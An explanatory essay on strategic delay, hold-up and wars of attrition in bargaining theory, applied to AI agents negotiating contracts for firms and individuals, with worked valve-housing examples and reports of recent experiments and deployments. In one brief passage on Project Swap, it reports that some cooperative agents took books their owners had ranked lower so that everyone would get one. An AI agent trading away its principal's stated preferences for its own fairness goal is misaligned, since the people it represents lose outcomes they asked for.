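# Strategic Delay, Hold-Up and Wars of Attrition Among AI Agents Bargaining for Principals

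## What do stalling, hold-up and attrition mean when AI agents bargain?

Companies and individuals have begun to let AI systems negotiate prices and contracts for them. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, explains why negotiators often waste part of a deal's value by delaying agreement in the hope of better terms, pressing for concessions from a partner who has already spent money on the project, or refusing to concede until the other side does. Whether AI systems also do these things, and for the same reasons, is a newer question. A negotiation over a machine part illustrates most of the terms needed to discuss it.

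A pump maker wants to buy 1,000 valve housings from a foundry, and each firm has an AI system negotiate for it. The two firms are the principals, because they bear the result. The AI systems are their agents, which make, accept and reject offers for them. In most recent studies, the agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The foundry could sell its furnace time to someone else, so it won't accept less than $60 a housing. The pump maker can buy a comparable housing elsewhere for $100, so it won't pay more than that. These alternatives are the firms' outside options, what each gets if it leaves the negotiation. Here they determine the firms' reservation values, $60 and $100, which are the worst prices each would accept. The $40 difference is the surplus on each housing, the total gain a deal creates over no deal. Any price in that range leaves at least one firm better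 off than no deal and neither worse off, so the agents only have to negotiate how to divide the surplus.

Waiting costs both firms money because the pump maker's assembly line is short of housings and the foundry's furnace is idle. Suppose each week of waiting reduces the value of whatever a firm gains by a tenth. Economists write this as a discount factor, δ, the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after one more round of waiting. Here a round is a week, so δ is 0.9. A more patient party has a higher δ.

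Now the foundry's agent offers $85, which would give the pump maker a gain of $15 a housing. The pump maker's agent replies that the offer is under review and waits a week, because it expects the foundry to come down to $75. If the foundry does, the pump maker gains $25 a week late, which is worth $22.50 today. This is stalling, which means choosing to delay to get better terms. It pays for the pump maker, but it cuts the foundry's gain from $25 to $13.50 and the two firms' combined gain from $40 to $36.

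Hold-up exploits money that one side has already spent, and it requires no delay. Suppose the housing requires a mould that fits no other customer's part and costs the foundry $12 per housing. Both firms talk of a price near $80, which would leave the foundry $8 after paying for the mould, and the foundry buys the mould on that understanding. The pump maker's agent then offers $65. The foundry can't recover the $12 whether or not it accepts, and $65 is still more than the $60 it needs from then on, so it accepts and loses $7 per housing. A foundry that foresees this won't buy the mould, and the two firms lose the $28 they could have shared (the $40 less the cost of the mould).

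In a war of attrition, both sides lose by waiting, and the first to give in gets the smaller share. Suppose the foundry's agent insists on $90 and the pump maker's on $70, and each week of deadlock costs each firm $1 a housing. Before waiting costs, the side that yields gains $10 and the other gains $30, so each agent can gain $20 more by outlasting the other. If one yields after ten weeks, it has lost its entire $10 gain, the winner keeps $20, and half the surplus is gone. If one walks out instead, the result is an impasse, in which the two sides fail to reach a deal that would have benefited both.

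To work out whether clever negotiators would do any of this, theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. One way to find it is backward induction, which means working out the last move first and then each earlier move in turn. Suppose the pump maker's agent makes one offer this week and, if the foundry's agent refuses, the foundry's agent makes a final take-it-or-leave-it offer next week. In that last week the pump maker's agent would accept any price just under $100, so the foundry would collect nearly all of the $40, which is worth $36 to it this week. The pump maker's agent therefore has to offer about $96 now, the foundry's agent gains nothing by refusing, and the deal closes at once. The foundry's patience affects the price even though nobody waits. The alternating-offers model, in which the two sides take turns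 proposing with no fixed last round, also ends in immediate agreement when each side knows everything about the other, so delay needs some further explanation.

### Why a late deal does not prove stalling

In the example, we know the motive for the lost week. An observer with only a log of offers would see that the deal came late but not why, because several innocent causes could produce the same log.

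The most ordinary reason for delay is search. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), each agent knows its own reservation price but not its opponent's, so the two must bargain to find out whether any price suits both. If the foundry's agent opens at $120 and the pump maker's at $50, they need the early rounds to learn whether a deal is possible, so it would be odd to call those rounds wasted.

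In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. A seller and a buyer bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. In the main runs, where each model faced a copy of itself, the agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The transcripts suggest that the delay came from the opening offers. In theory, the first offer should be designed to make the buyer reveal whether demand is high or low, but selling agents that moved first tended to propose about 60 units, midway between the two, and the agents then needed more rounds to correct that guess. The strongest models took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and also realized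 more of the available surplus before any discount for time (98.9 percent against 91.0), which fits the idea that they were looking for better contracts.

In one of Liang and Xu's comparisons, talks lasted 0.43 rounds longer when GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini than when the roles were swapped. GPT-5.2 earned $931 as the seller, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 in that role. Liang and Xu interpret this as the stronger model's willingness to delay and extend that interpretation to long negotiations between top models generally. This is hard to reconcile with their account of the same rounds as search, though either could be right. A seller that makes tougher and better-calculated offers would also produce longer talks and a higher profit, so a count of rounds cannot distinguish such offers from willingness to delay.

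Agents also miscalculate. In the same experiment, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them; for GPT-4o-mini the figure was 36.2 percent. Most of these errors came from buyers overestimating their revenue. Newer models can still make such mistakes. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept an offer that would have left it worse off, even though it knew its own value or cost. This happened only in negotiations where the agents had limited information, never in those with full information. Safeguards blocked every attempt, and in one of the published conversations both agents ended up with nothing. An agent that misjudges a bad offer can presumably also misjudge a good one and reject it, adding an unnecessary round of bargaining.

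In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents negotiate a hiring package within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. Agents that were told the time limit only at the start closed 12 deals out of 300, while agents that also saw the remaining time at every turn closed 97 out of 300. The offers were worth nearly the same in both conditions, but the agents that could see the time accepted far more of them. When the limit was on turns instead of time, the same model closed between 98 and 100 percent of its deals. If the agents had been holding out for better terms, they should have done so under a turn limit too. More likely, many of the negotiations failed because the agents did not notice how little time was left, or did not act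 on it. Still, two thirds of the negotiations failed even when the agents could see the remaining time, so not knowing the time cannot be the whole explanation.

To call a delay stalling, we need reason to think that the agent had an acceptable deal available, recognized it as acceptable, and passed it up because it expected a better one. An experimenter can come close to showing this by removing other causes of delay. They can check the agents' arithmetic, show them the time, and tell them each other's reservation values so that they have nothing to search for. If the agents still delay, and delay more when waiting promises better terms, stalling is the natural explanation.

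### What changes when software bargains

Textbook models treat a round of bargaining as a stretch of real time, but a round between two language models takes seconds, as Liang and Xu point out. The delays that matter to a firm come from human review and approval, or from slow computer systems. For the pump maker they also come from a stopped assembly line and late deliveries, and for the foundry from castings that sit in a warehouse. At a discount factor of 0.9 per round, a deal in round three is worth 19 percent less on paper than the same deal in round one, even though the principal may have lost only a minute. Liang and Xu therefore treat their own figure for discounted losses, about a third of the surplus in the main runs, as a stress test of what happens when delay is costly, not as an estimate of what a real firm would lose.

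Ten extra rounds of haggling may add almost no delay if a manager will not look at the contract until Thursday anyway. But a single extra round could add a week if it sends the contract back for a second approval.

Software can also stall in one negotiation without taking time from the others. A human buyer who spends a week wearing down one supplier has a week less for the rest. Walmart's negotiating chatbot runs 2,000 negotiations at once, according to *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, published by the supply-chain trade association ASCM. At that scale, a flaw in how the model bargains affects every contract it negotiates. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition in which entrants from more than 40 countries wrote agents that conducted over 180,000 negotiations. The winning agent prepared anew before each of its nearly 400 negotiations.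 Another was instructed to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Its opponents walked away so often that it struggled to secure much value for itself.

The principal writes the agent's instructions. A firm has little control over how patient its human buyer feels, but it can tell an agent to bargain as though delay would hurt the firm only slightly or ruin it. This prompted patience need not match what the firm would actually lose by waiting. An instruction can also rule out concessions. If a pump maker orders its agent never to pay more than $70 and the model obeys, the firm has created the stubborn party in the war of attrition described above.

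### Where agents already negotiate

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and cannot negotiate properly with all of them. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues explain in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that around 20 percent had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than it brought in. Walmart turned to a chatbot from Pactum that bargains with the suppliers' human staff within limits Walmart sets in advance. In an early pilot in Canada, covering goods and services such as shopping carts and fleet services, the chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of participating suppliers against a target of 20 percent, ASCM reports. It saved 1.5 percent on average, and an agreement took 11 days.

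Those 11 days don't show whether anyone was stalling. The suppliers were people who answered at their own pace, which they told Walmart they liked. Some may have held out on purpose, while others may have been on holiday. The process was still quicker than the older method, which took up to several weeks according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. It is also unclear why 36 percent of suppliers signed nothing, since the published results do not separate an impasse from a case in which no terms would have suited both sides.

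Other firms differ mainly in where they leave a human in the process. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart now lets AI settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk a human expert signs off the final agreement. It classes the systems at the telecom firms Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom as semi-autonomous. The vendor Pactum reports more than 50 large companies as customers and more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations at one of them, Honeywell. Pactum's figures measure volume, savings and turnaround. Detecting stalling would instead require timestamped offers and some record of what each side would have accepted.

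Trades with an agent on both sides are easier to study in an experiment. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and let Claude agents buy and sell their real belongings without going back to them for approval. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the run whose deals were honored. The haggling was quick: one agent asked $75 for a worn folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled at $65. In parallel runs, some participants had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, and the same bike sold for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

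*Project Deal* measures who got the better price but provides almost no evidence about delay. The software called on agents in random order, so a long silence might mean only that an agent's turn had not come. Sellers already owned what they were selling, so there was little opportunity for hold-up. More than 500 items were on offer and 186 sold, but many of the rest may have had no willing buyer.

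A more controlled sequel in September 2026 had employees' agents trade books. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their owners' tastes, with bargaining tactics mattering less. According to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, some of the more cooperative agents took books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. The article also relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic is weighing how often an agent should check back with its user during a negotiation. Each check would make a process that otherwise takes minutes depend on a person's working hours.

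## Why do rational bargainers delay agreement?

If two bargainers both foresee that a month of haggling will end at $80, they would do better to sign at $80 today. Yet unions strike, and litigants spend years in court before settling on terms they could have agreed on at the start. To explain these delays, economists started with the alternating-offers model and asked which of its assumptions they had to drop.

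### Why a deal should close at once

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, set out this model with two players who divide a pie of size 1. If player 2 refuses player 1's proposal, a round passes and player 2 proposes. There is no last round. The players know each other's discount factors, δ1 and δ2.

Ray (2006) points out in *Binding Agreements I* that any division can be an equilibrium unless empty threats are excluded. Suppose the foundry's agent vows to refuse anything less than $35 of the $40 surplus on each valve housing. If the pump maker's agent believes this, its best reply is to offer $35. But the threat is empty, because even a foundry that expects $35 next week should take $32 today. At a discount factor of 0.9, next week's $35 is worth only $31.50. Rubinstein therefore allows only strategies that each player would want to carry out at every point in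 the game, including points that play never reaches, a requirement economists call subgame perfection.

Let x be the share player 1 gets when it proposes, and y the share player 2 gets when it proposes. If player 2 refuses an offer, it gets y one round later, which is worth δ2y now. Player 1 has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more, so x = 1 − δ2y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ1x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − δ2 + δ1δ2x, and therefore

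x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

This calculation assumes that each player makes the same proposal every time, an assumption Ray's proof doesn't need. Let m1 be the smallest share player 1 could get as proposer in any equilibrium, and M2 the largest share player 2 could get as proposer. Player 2 accepts anything above δ2M2, so m1 is at least 1 − δ2M2. Player 1 refuses anything below δ1m1, so M2 is at most 1 − δ1m1. Together, these bounds imply that m1 is at least (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2). The same argument with the largest and smallest shares swapped shows that player 1's largest possible share is at most the same number, so there is only one equilibrium division. The proposer can get its share immediately and would lose by waiting, so the deal closes in the first round.

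With both discount factors at 0.9, the first proposer gets 1/1.9 of the surplus, or about $21 of the $40. Each housing sells for $78.95 if the pump maker's agent proposes first and $81.05 if the foundry's does. If the pump maker is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, it gets only $14.29 even when it proposes first, and pays $85.71. Its impatience costs it almost $7 a housing, even though the two sides agree immediately. Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed sum per round instead of discounting. If the first proposer pays less per round than the other player, it takes the whole surplus, again without delay.

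Rational bargainers may delay agreement when at least one side does not know what the deal is worth to the other. Economists developed this explanation in the 1980s, and it improved on the view, held for decades, that real delays must be blunders. *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) quotes the economist John Hicks, who thought most strikes were "doubtless the result of faulty negotiation".

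### Waiting to learn what the buyer will pay

Suppose a seller has an item that cost it nothing. The buyer values it at either 10 or 4, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. The seller names a price, and if the buyer refuses, the seller names another price in the next round. Both have a discount factor of 0.5 per round.

The seller could ask 4 at once and earn 4 for certain, since either buyer would accept. It does better to ask 7 first and then 4 if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the item at 10 gains 3 by paying 7 now. Waiting for the price of 4 would bring a gain of 6 one round later, which is also worth 3 now because a round's delay halves the value of a gain. The buyer is indifferent and, by convention, accepts. At any higher first price this buyer would wait, so 7 is the most the seller can ask. A buyer who values the item at 4 refuses 7 and buys in the second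 round. The seller therefore gets 7 immediately half the time, and 4 a round late, worth 2, the other half. Its expected gain is 4.5.

The seller's extra half a unit reduces the two sides' combined surplus by a full unit. If they always traded at once, the expected surplus would be 7, the average of 10 and 4. Under the 7-then-4 plan, the low-value sale happens a round late and loses half its value of 4, or 2. Since this happens half the time, the expected surplus falls by 1 to 6, of which the seller expects 4.5 and the buyer 1.5.

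The seller is using delay to sort buyers by how much they mind waiting, which economists call screening. This meets the definition of stalling, because the seller passes up a certain sale at 4 in the hope of better terms. If the chance of a high-value buyer were below 40 percent, the seller would do better to ask 4 immediately.

The two-round limit makes no difference here. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives formulas for a seller that can keep cutting its price indefinitely, and for these values they again yield prices of 7 and then 4. By the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, no voluntary, unsubsidized procedure can avoid every such loss when it is uncertain whether a worthwhile trade exists.

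### Why fast offers weaken the seller

The seller in the example would like to hold its price at 10, which would earn it 5 on average if the buyer believed the price would never fall. But if only a low-value buyer would refuse 10, the seller's best move after a refusal is to cut the price to 4. A high-value buyer foresees the cut and won't pay much more than 4 if the cut will come soon.

How soon depends on the time between offers. A shorter interval means a discount factor closer to 1, and with the values above the same formulas give these results:

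| Discount factor between offers | First price | Seller's expected gain | Expected surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.00 | 4.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 4.60 | 4.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.06 | 4.01 | 0.02 |

Bargaining still takes two rounds when the buyer's value is low, but the rounds become so short that the delay wastes almost nothing. The seller earns barely more than if it had asked for 4 at the start.

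Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose its power over price if it could revise the price often enough, because buyers would wait for the next cut. This claim is known as the Coase conjecture. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson later proved a version for bargaining. If even the lowest-value buyer values the item at clearly more than it costs the seller, then as the interval between offers shrinks, the first price falls toward that buyer's value and the sale happens almost at once.

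Being able to revise its price even once a week can greatly lower a seller's opening price. Ausubel and colleagues consider a seller with zero cost and a buyer whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, at an interest rate of 10 percent a year. A seller that could commit to one price would ask 0.5. If it can revise its price weekly, it opens at 0.042, and if daily, at 0.0163.

Letting the buyer make counteroffers does not change much. A serious counteroffer reveals that the buyer's value is high, which the seller can then exploit, while silence leads the seller to cut its price. Ausubel and colleagues report that when the discount factor in the same example is above about 0.84, the buyer should make only counteroffers it expects the seller to refuse. They restrict this result, like the opening prices above, to equilibria in which behavior depends on the seller's current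 beliefs and not on the whole history of offers.

Without that restriction, a seller facing buyers whose values run all the way down to its cost can keep its power. It starts with a price near 0.5 and lowers it very slowly. It doesn't cut faster because buyers would then expect the price to collapse. Many low-value buyers therefore wait a long time, no matter how quickly the seller can make new offers.

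### What changes when a round takes seconds

Two AI agents can exchange offers every ten seconds. If waiting reduces their principals' gains by a tenth per week, as in the valve-housing example, a ten-second wait reduces them by about two millionths. With values of 10 and 4, a selling agent would open at roughly 4.00001. On these assumptions, fast agents should settle almost immediately, and the buyer should keep nearly all the benefit of its private information.

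A firm that sells through such an agent might therefore prefer a slower one. If a manager must approve each price cut and does so once a week, the seller can lower its price only weekly, however quickly the software replies, and the opening price rises to 4.60. An approval rule adopted for safety could also improve the seller's bargaining position, as long as the buyer knows about it and believes the manager won't make an exception.

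The Coase prediction also depends on why bargainers lose by waiting. In Liang and Xu's negotiations among nine models, a round took seconds, but the prompts set discount factors of 0.4 to 0.9 per round. Liang and Xu note that the prediction depends on how one interprets these factors, and that a risk of breakdown is a more natural interpretation than impatience when rounds are this short. If every refusal carries a one-in-ten chance that the other side will leave for good, the effective discount factor is about 0.9 whether a round takes a second or a week. Screening is then worthwhile again, even with faster software.

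The theoretical benchmark includes some screening. When the selling agent opens, a buyer with high demand should accept in the first round, while a buyer with low demand should make a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second. When the buying agent opens, the seller can infer the level of demand from its offer, so they should agree in the first round. The benchmark average is 1.25 rounds, but the agents took 2.98, so rational screening of this kind accounts for only a small part of the delay.

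Faster bargaining doesn't prevent delay when the seller knows something about the item that affects its worth to the buyer. Suppose a used casting machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and only the seller knows which. A faulty machine is worth nothing to the seller and $5,000 to the buyer. A sound one is worth $10,000 to the seller and $12,000 to the buyer. The buyer makes all the offers. The machine is worth $8,500 to the buyer on average, so the buyer would lose money on average by opening at $10,000, the least that the owner of a sound machine would accept.

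Ausubel and colleagues solve the case where offers follow one another almost instantly. The buyer opens at $2,500, and 60 percent of sellers with faulty machines accept. The others hold out along with the owners of sound machines, and the buyer pays them $10,000 once waiting has reduced the value of that payment to $2,500. If the value falls by a tenth each week, this takes about 13 weeks. If the wait were any shorter, every owner of a faulty machine would hold out for the higher price. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, list other conditions under which delay persists even when offers are fast, including risk aversion and the arrival of new traders, and add one of their own, in which bargainers try to appear stubborn.

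### Silence as a signal

In the screening example, the buyer can only accept or refuse. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987) also lets bargainers choose how long to wait before replying. A buyer with a low value can then prove it by delaying the reply.

Take the buyer who values the item at 10 or 4 again, and suppose that the minimum time between offers is negligible. If the seller knew the buyer's value, Rubinstein's formula would split the surplus evenly, at a price of 5 for the high-value buyer or 2 for the low-value buyer. When the seller thinks the higher value is likely enough, it opens at 5. A high-value buyer accepts, while a low-value buyer refuses, stays silent for a time, and then offers 2, which the seller accepts. The silence has to last long enough that a high-value buyer would not copy it. That buyer gains 5 by accepting at once and would gain 8 by paying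 2 later, so the delay has to reduce the value of later gains to five eighths. If gains lose a tenth of their value each week, the silence lasts about four and a half weeks.

Any buyer can say that it can't pay much. Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* explains why delay is more convincing than words. A buyer who expects a large gain loses more from each week of waiting than one who expects a small gain. If waiting cost every buyer the same fixed amount, such as a fee per message, delay would reveal nothing about a buyer's value.

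Cramton also extends the model to cases where neither side knows the other's value. Both sides begin by waiting, and each grows more pessimistic as time passes, because a partner with much to gain would already have made an offer. The less patient side eventually makes an offer that reveals its value. The other side either accepts or waits again before making a counteroffer, which the first side accepts. If both can gain from a trade, they complete it after at most two offers, though possibly after a long time. Cramton presents this equilibrium, one of a continuum, as one way rational bargainers might behave.

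The delay in Admati and Perry's model does not vanish as the minimum time between offers shrinks, but it requires that nobody can interrupt the buyer's silence. Once the low-value buyer has committed to waiting, the seller knows that the buyer's value is 4, and both would rather sign at 2 immediately. If the seller could make that offer during the silence, a high-value buyer would go silent too, to get the same price, and silence would no longer distinguish the two types of buyer. An AI agent that answers messages at any hour is badly suited to this tactic. Its principal could switch it off for a month, but this would work only if the seller believed it had no other way to reach the firm.

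Strikes offer a way to test these theories, because the union is like a seller that does not know how much the firm can pay. Both screening and signalling imply that firms able to pay more settle early at higher wages, while less profitable firms endure a strike to get lower wages. The evidence is mixed. Ausubel and colleagues cite one American study in which wages fell by 3 percent per 100 days of strike, and another that found no significant relationship.

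Neither theory, in its basic form, fits the length and frequency of strikes well. American strikes lasted about 40 days on average, which may be too long for the screening model if the two sides can make offers every day. The standard signalling model predicts a dispute in more than half of all negotiations, but strikes occurred in only 10 to 20 percent. Adding realistic details improves the fit. For example, a strike can last much longer if it costs little until the firm's inventories run out. Chun and colleagues discuss a harder objection, that a firm really in difficulty could open its books. They reply that even accurate accounts would leave the union somewhat unsure what the firm could afford.

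### Delay when nothing is hidden

Rational bargainers can delay agreement even without private information. In *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, Fernandez and Glazer (1991) describe a union and a firm that take turns proposing a wage and know everything about each other. After each refusal, the union decides whether to strike for that period or keep working at the old wage. This additional decision creates many equilibria, some with several periods of strikes before an agreement.

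Suppose, for example, that a firm earns $100 a week before wages, the old contract pays the workers $50 of that, and a strike reduces both sides' income to zero. The discount factor is 0.9 per week. In one equilibrium, the union never strikes, so the firm has no reason to raise the wage above $50. In another, the union strikes whenever the firm refuses its demand, and the wage rises to about $76 if the union proposes first. The union is willing to strike because backing down even once would lead both sides to expect the $50 wage from then on.

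These two equilibria can support a third, in which the union strikes for two weeks and then both sides agree on $65. For the union, $65 a week starting in two weeks is worth the same as $52.65 a week starting now. It keeps striking because if it returned to work or tried to settle early, both sides would switch to the equilibrium in which it gets $50. If the firm uses its turn to propose in the second week to try to end the strike, both sides switch to the equilibrium in which the union is tough. The firm then keeps only about $26 a week, compared with the equivalent of $31.50 if it waits. Neither side gains by ending the strike early, although both would be better off if they had signed at $65 on the first day. The strike destroys 19 percent of the value they had to share.

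In the 1989 working-paper version of their article, Fernandez and Glazer show that the strikes can take up real time even when the parties make offers faster.

Threats matter here because the parties can act between offers. In Rubinstein's model, acceptance ends the game, so nobody can punish a player for accepting, and a proposer only has to offer slightly more than the other side would get by refusing. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, replace the strike decision with any game the two sides might play while they disagree. Delay becomes possible if one side can be induced to give something up during the disagreement and the other side gains more than the first loses. In one of their examples, one side gives up 0.2 and the other gains 0.6, and the game has several equilibria if the players are patient enough. In a second example, one side would have to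 give up 1.1 for the other to gain 0.9, and immediate agreement is the only equilibrium.

A pump maker and a foundry renegotiating a contract are like the firm and the union, since the foundry can slow its deliveries while they talk. Two strangers haggling over a single purchase usually have nothing comparable to threaten. With three or more parties, though, even pure bargaining can have inefficient equilibria. Ray describes an arrangement in which a party that rejects an improper proposal gets the whole pie in the next round. With three parties, this works whenever the discount factor is above one half.

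Such equilibria show that delay can be rational, but they do little to predict when it will happen. The same union and firm could agree on the first day or strike for two weeks, and the model does not determine which. Chun and colleagues object that the threats that sustain the delay are too complicated to be credible in practice, and that with so many equilibria, prediction is nearly impossible. Houba and Wen show in *On Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents* that when the two sides differ in patience, a delayed agreement can be better for both than many immediate ones. The clearest prediction Chun and colleagues find in the original model is that the maximum length of a strike is greater when the old wage is lower and the firm more profitable.

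## How does a war of attrition work?

In a war of attrition, each side decides only when to give in. Either side can end the contest at any moment by accepting the other's terms, and it holds out only because the other might yield first, so if both understand this, all of the delay is stalling. Fernandez and Glazer's strike model gave the two sides more choices, since they could propose any wage and had several ways to punish each other.

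### Two rivals and one prize

The first version of the model came from biology. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) considered animals that compete by displaying, without fighting, until one of them leaves. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth V and each side loses c for every hour the contest lasts. No fixed quitting time can be stable, because if every animal left after three hours, one that stayed a moment longer would always win. But if they all kept raising the limit, they would soon lose more than the prize was worth, and an animal that left immediately would do better.

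The stable behavior is to quit at random, at a rate that makes the opponent indifferent between leaving now and waiting a little longer. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, derives this rate in one step. Let λ be the rate at which the opponent quits, so that it quits in the next short interval dt with probability λdt. Waiting through that interval costs c·dt and brings an expected gain of V·λdt. The two are equal when

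λ = c/V.

With a prize of 10 and a cost of 1 an hour, each side quits at a rate of 0.1 an hour. The contest ends when either side quits, so it ends at a rate of 0.2 an hour and lasts 5 hours on average. Each side therefore spends 5 on average, and together they spend as much as the prize is worth. Each side wins the prize half the time, so its expected gain is 5 − 5 = 0, the same as if it had left at the start.

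These contests vary widely in length. About 18 percent end within the first hour, while 14 percent last more than ten. A side that has waited ten hours has already spent as much as the prize is worth, but it faces the same choice as at the beginning, because another hour still costs 1 and the opponent is as likely to quit in that hour as in any other. A long deadlock therefore doesn't prove that either side has made a mistake.

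The deadlock over valve housings, with the foundry's agent insisting on $90 and the pump maker's on $70, works the same way. Winning is worth $20 more than yielding, and each week of delay costs each firm $1, so each agent yields at a rate of 1/20 a week and the deadlock lasts ten weeks on average. Each firm's expected gain is $10, the same as it would get by yielding on the first day. Together the firms expect to gain $20 of the $40 surplus, and the other $20 is lost to waiting.

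Maynard Smith also argued that a contestant should not reveal how long it intends to stay, because an opponent that knows the contestant will leave soon can outlast it. He therefore predicted that animals would display at constant intensity until they gave up. Simpson's study of Siamese fighting fish fits this prediction fairly well, since eventual winners and losers behaved much alike until near the end.

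### Who should give in?

The same game also has equilibria in which neither side wastes anything. If the pump maker expects the foundry never to yield, it should yield immediately, and the foundry then has no reason to change its plan. There is also an equilibrium in which the foundry yields immediately and the pump maker never does. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) describes the full set of equilibria, which can also include a continuum between these extremes. In those, one side yields at the start with some probability, and if it doesn't, both then yield at the usual rates.

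When the prize is worth more to one side, the equilibrium with random quitting oddly favors the other side. In Levin's example, the cost is 1, the first player values the prize at 5 and the second values it at 10. Each player's quitting rate has to keep the other indifferent, so the first quits at a rate of 1/10 and the second at 1/5. As a result, the first player wins two thirds of the time. Levin suggests that it may be more realistic for the first player to drop out immediately.

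Animals can settle a contest by convention. As Maynard Smith points out, rational contestants would agree to toss a coin, and any visible difference between them can also settle the contest, even if it doesn't affect who would last longer. Suppose the second to arrive always leaves. If it stayed, it would face an opponent prepared to wait longer than the prize is worth, so it does better to leave. In an experiment by Kummer, a male baboon that had watched another male pair up with a female did not challenge him. When Kummer reversed the two males' roles with a different female, the first arrival again kept her. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found that when contestants have private information, even a difference that affects nobody's payoff can support very unequal behavior.

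With so many equilibria, the model does not determine who will win or how long the war will last. A small chance that one of the bargainers really will never yield removes most of this ambiguity.

### A small chance of real stubbornness

Anyone can claim that they will never back down, and in *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) suppose that this claim is occasionally true. Two sides divide a surplus of 1, and each demands a share α greater than one half, so the demands conflict. With probability z, a side is a commitment type, which never accepts less than its demand. Otherwise it is rational and can either keep imitating a commitment type or concede. Conceding gives it 1 − α and its opponent α.

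Here, waiting reduces the value of the payoff by postponing it. At a discount rate of r, a payoff t weeks away is worth e^(−rt) times what it would be worth today. If r = 0.1, a payoff one week away is worth about 90 percent as much, close to the discount factor of 0.9 in earlier examples.

A side that waits for a short interval dt loses interest on the 1 − α it could have had, which costs it r(1 − α)dt. If the opponent concedes in that interval, the side gets α instead of 1 − α, a gain of 2α − 1. For it to be indifferent, the opponent must concede at the rate

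λ = r(1 − α)/(2α − 1).

This is c/V again, with r(1 − α) as the cost of waiting and 2α − 1 as the prize.

The possibility of commitment types also limits how long rational bargainers hold out. Only rational bargainers concede, so the longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be committed. This probability, called the side's reputation, starts at z and grows to z·e^(λt) by time t, reaching 1 when t = −ln(z)/λ. By then every rational bargainer has conceded, and anyone still holding out will never concede.

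Suppose each side demands 60 percent, the discount rate is 0.1 a week, and 5 percent of bargainers are commitment types. The concession rate is 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 a week, and the contest runs as follows:

| Week | Chance that neither side has conceded | Chance that a side still holding out is committed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 5 | 13.5% | 13.6% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 37% |
| 15 | 0.25% | 100% |

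Each rational side expects 0.4 of the surplus, which is what it would get by conceding at once. In the valve housing negotiation, the foundry demands $84 and the pump maker insists on $76. Each expects $16 of the $40 surplus, and about $8 is lost to delay.

Almost all of that loss comes from late deals. An impasse requires both sides to be commitment types, which happens once in 400 negotiations. Most delays are also short, and the average is about two and a half weeks. If both sides demanded 80 percent instead, the concession rate would fall to 0.033 a week, the contest could last 90 weeks, and each rational side would expect to get only 0.2. Bigger demands slow concessions because each side gets less by yielding and more by winning.

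The wasteless equilibria disappear. Suppose every rational foundry yields at once because it expects every pump maker to hold out forever. Any foundry still holding out a moment later must then be committed, so a rational pump maker should give in to it. But a rational foundry would foresee this and wait that extra moment too. Abreu and Gul show that only one equilibrium survives. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) found that people in laboratory experiments also imitate stubborn opponents.

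### Why nobody proposes a compromise

In a real negotiation, the foundry's agent could propose a compromise of $80 instead of holding out or giving in. This would reveal that it is not a commitment type. The pump maker's agent might still be one, and as long as it keeps that reputation, it can expect the foundry to yield soon. It therefore refuses $80 and continues to insist on $76, and the foundry's agent ends up conceding fully.

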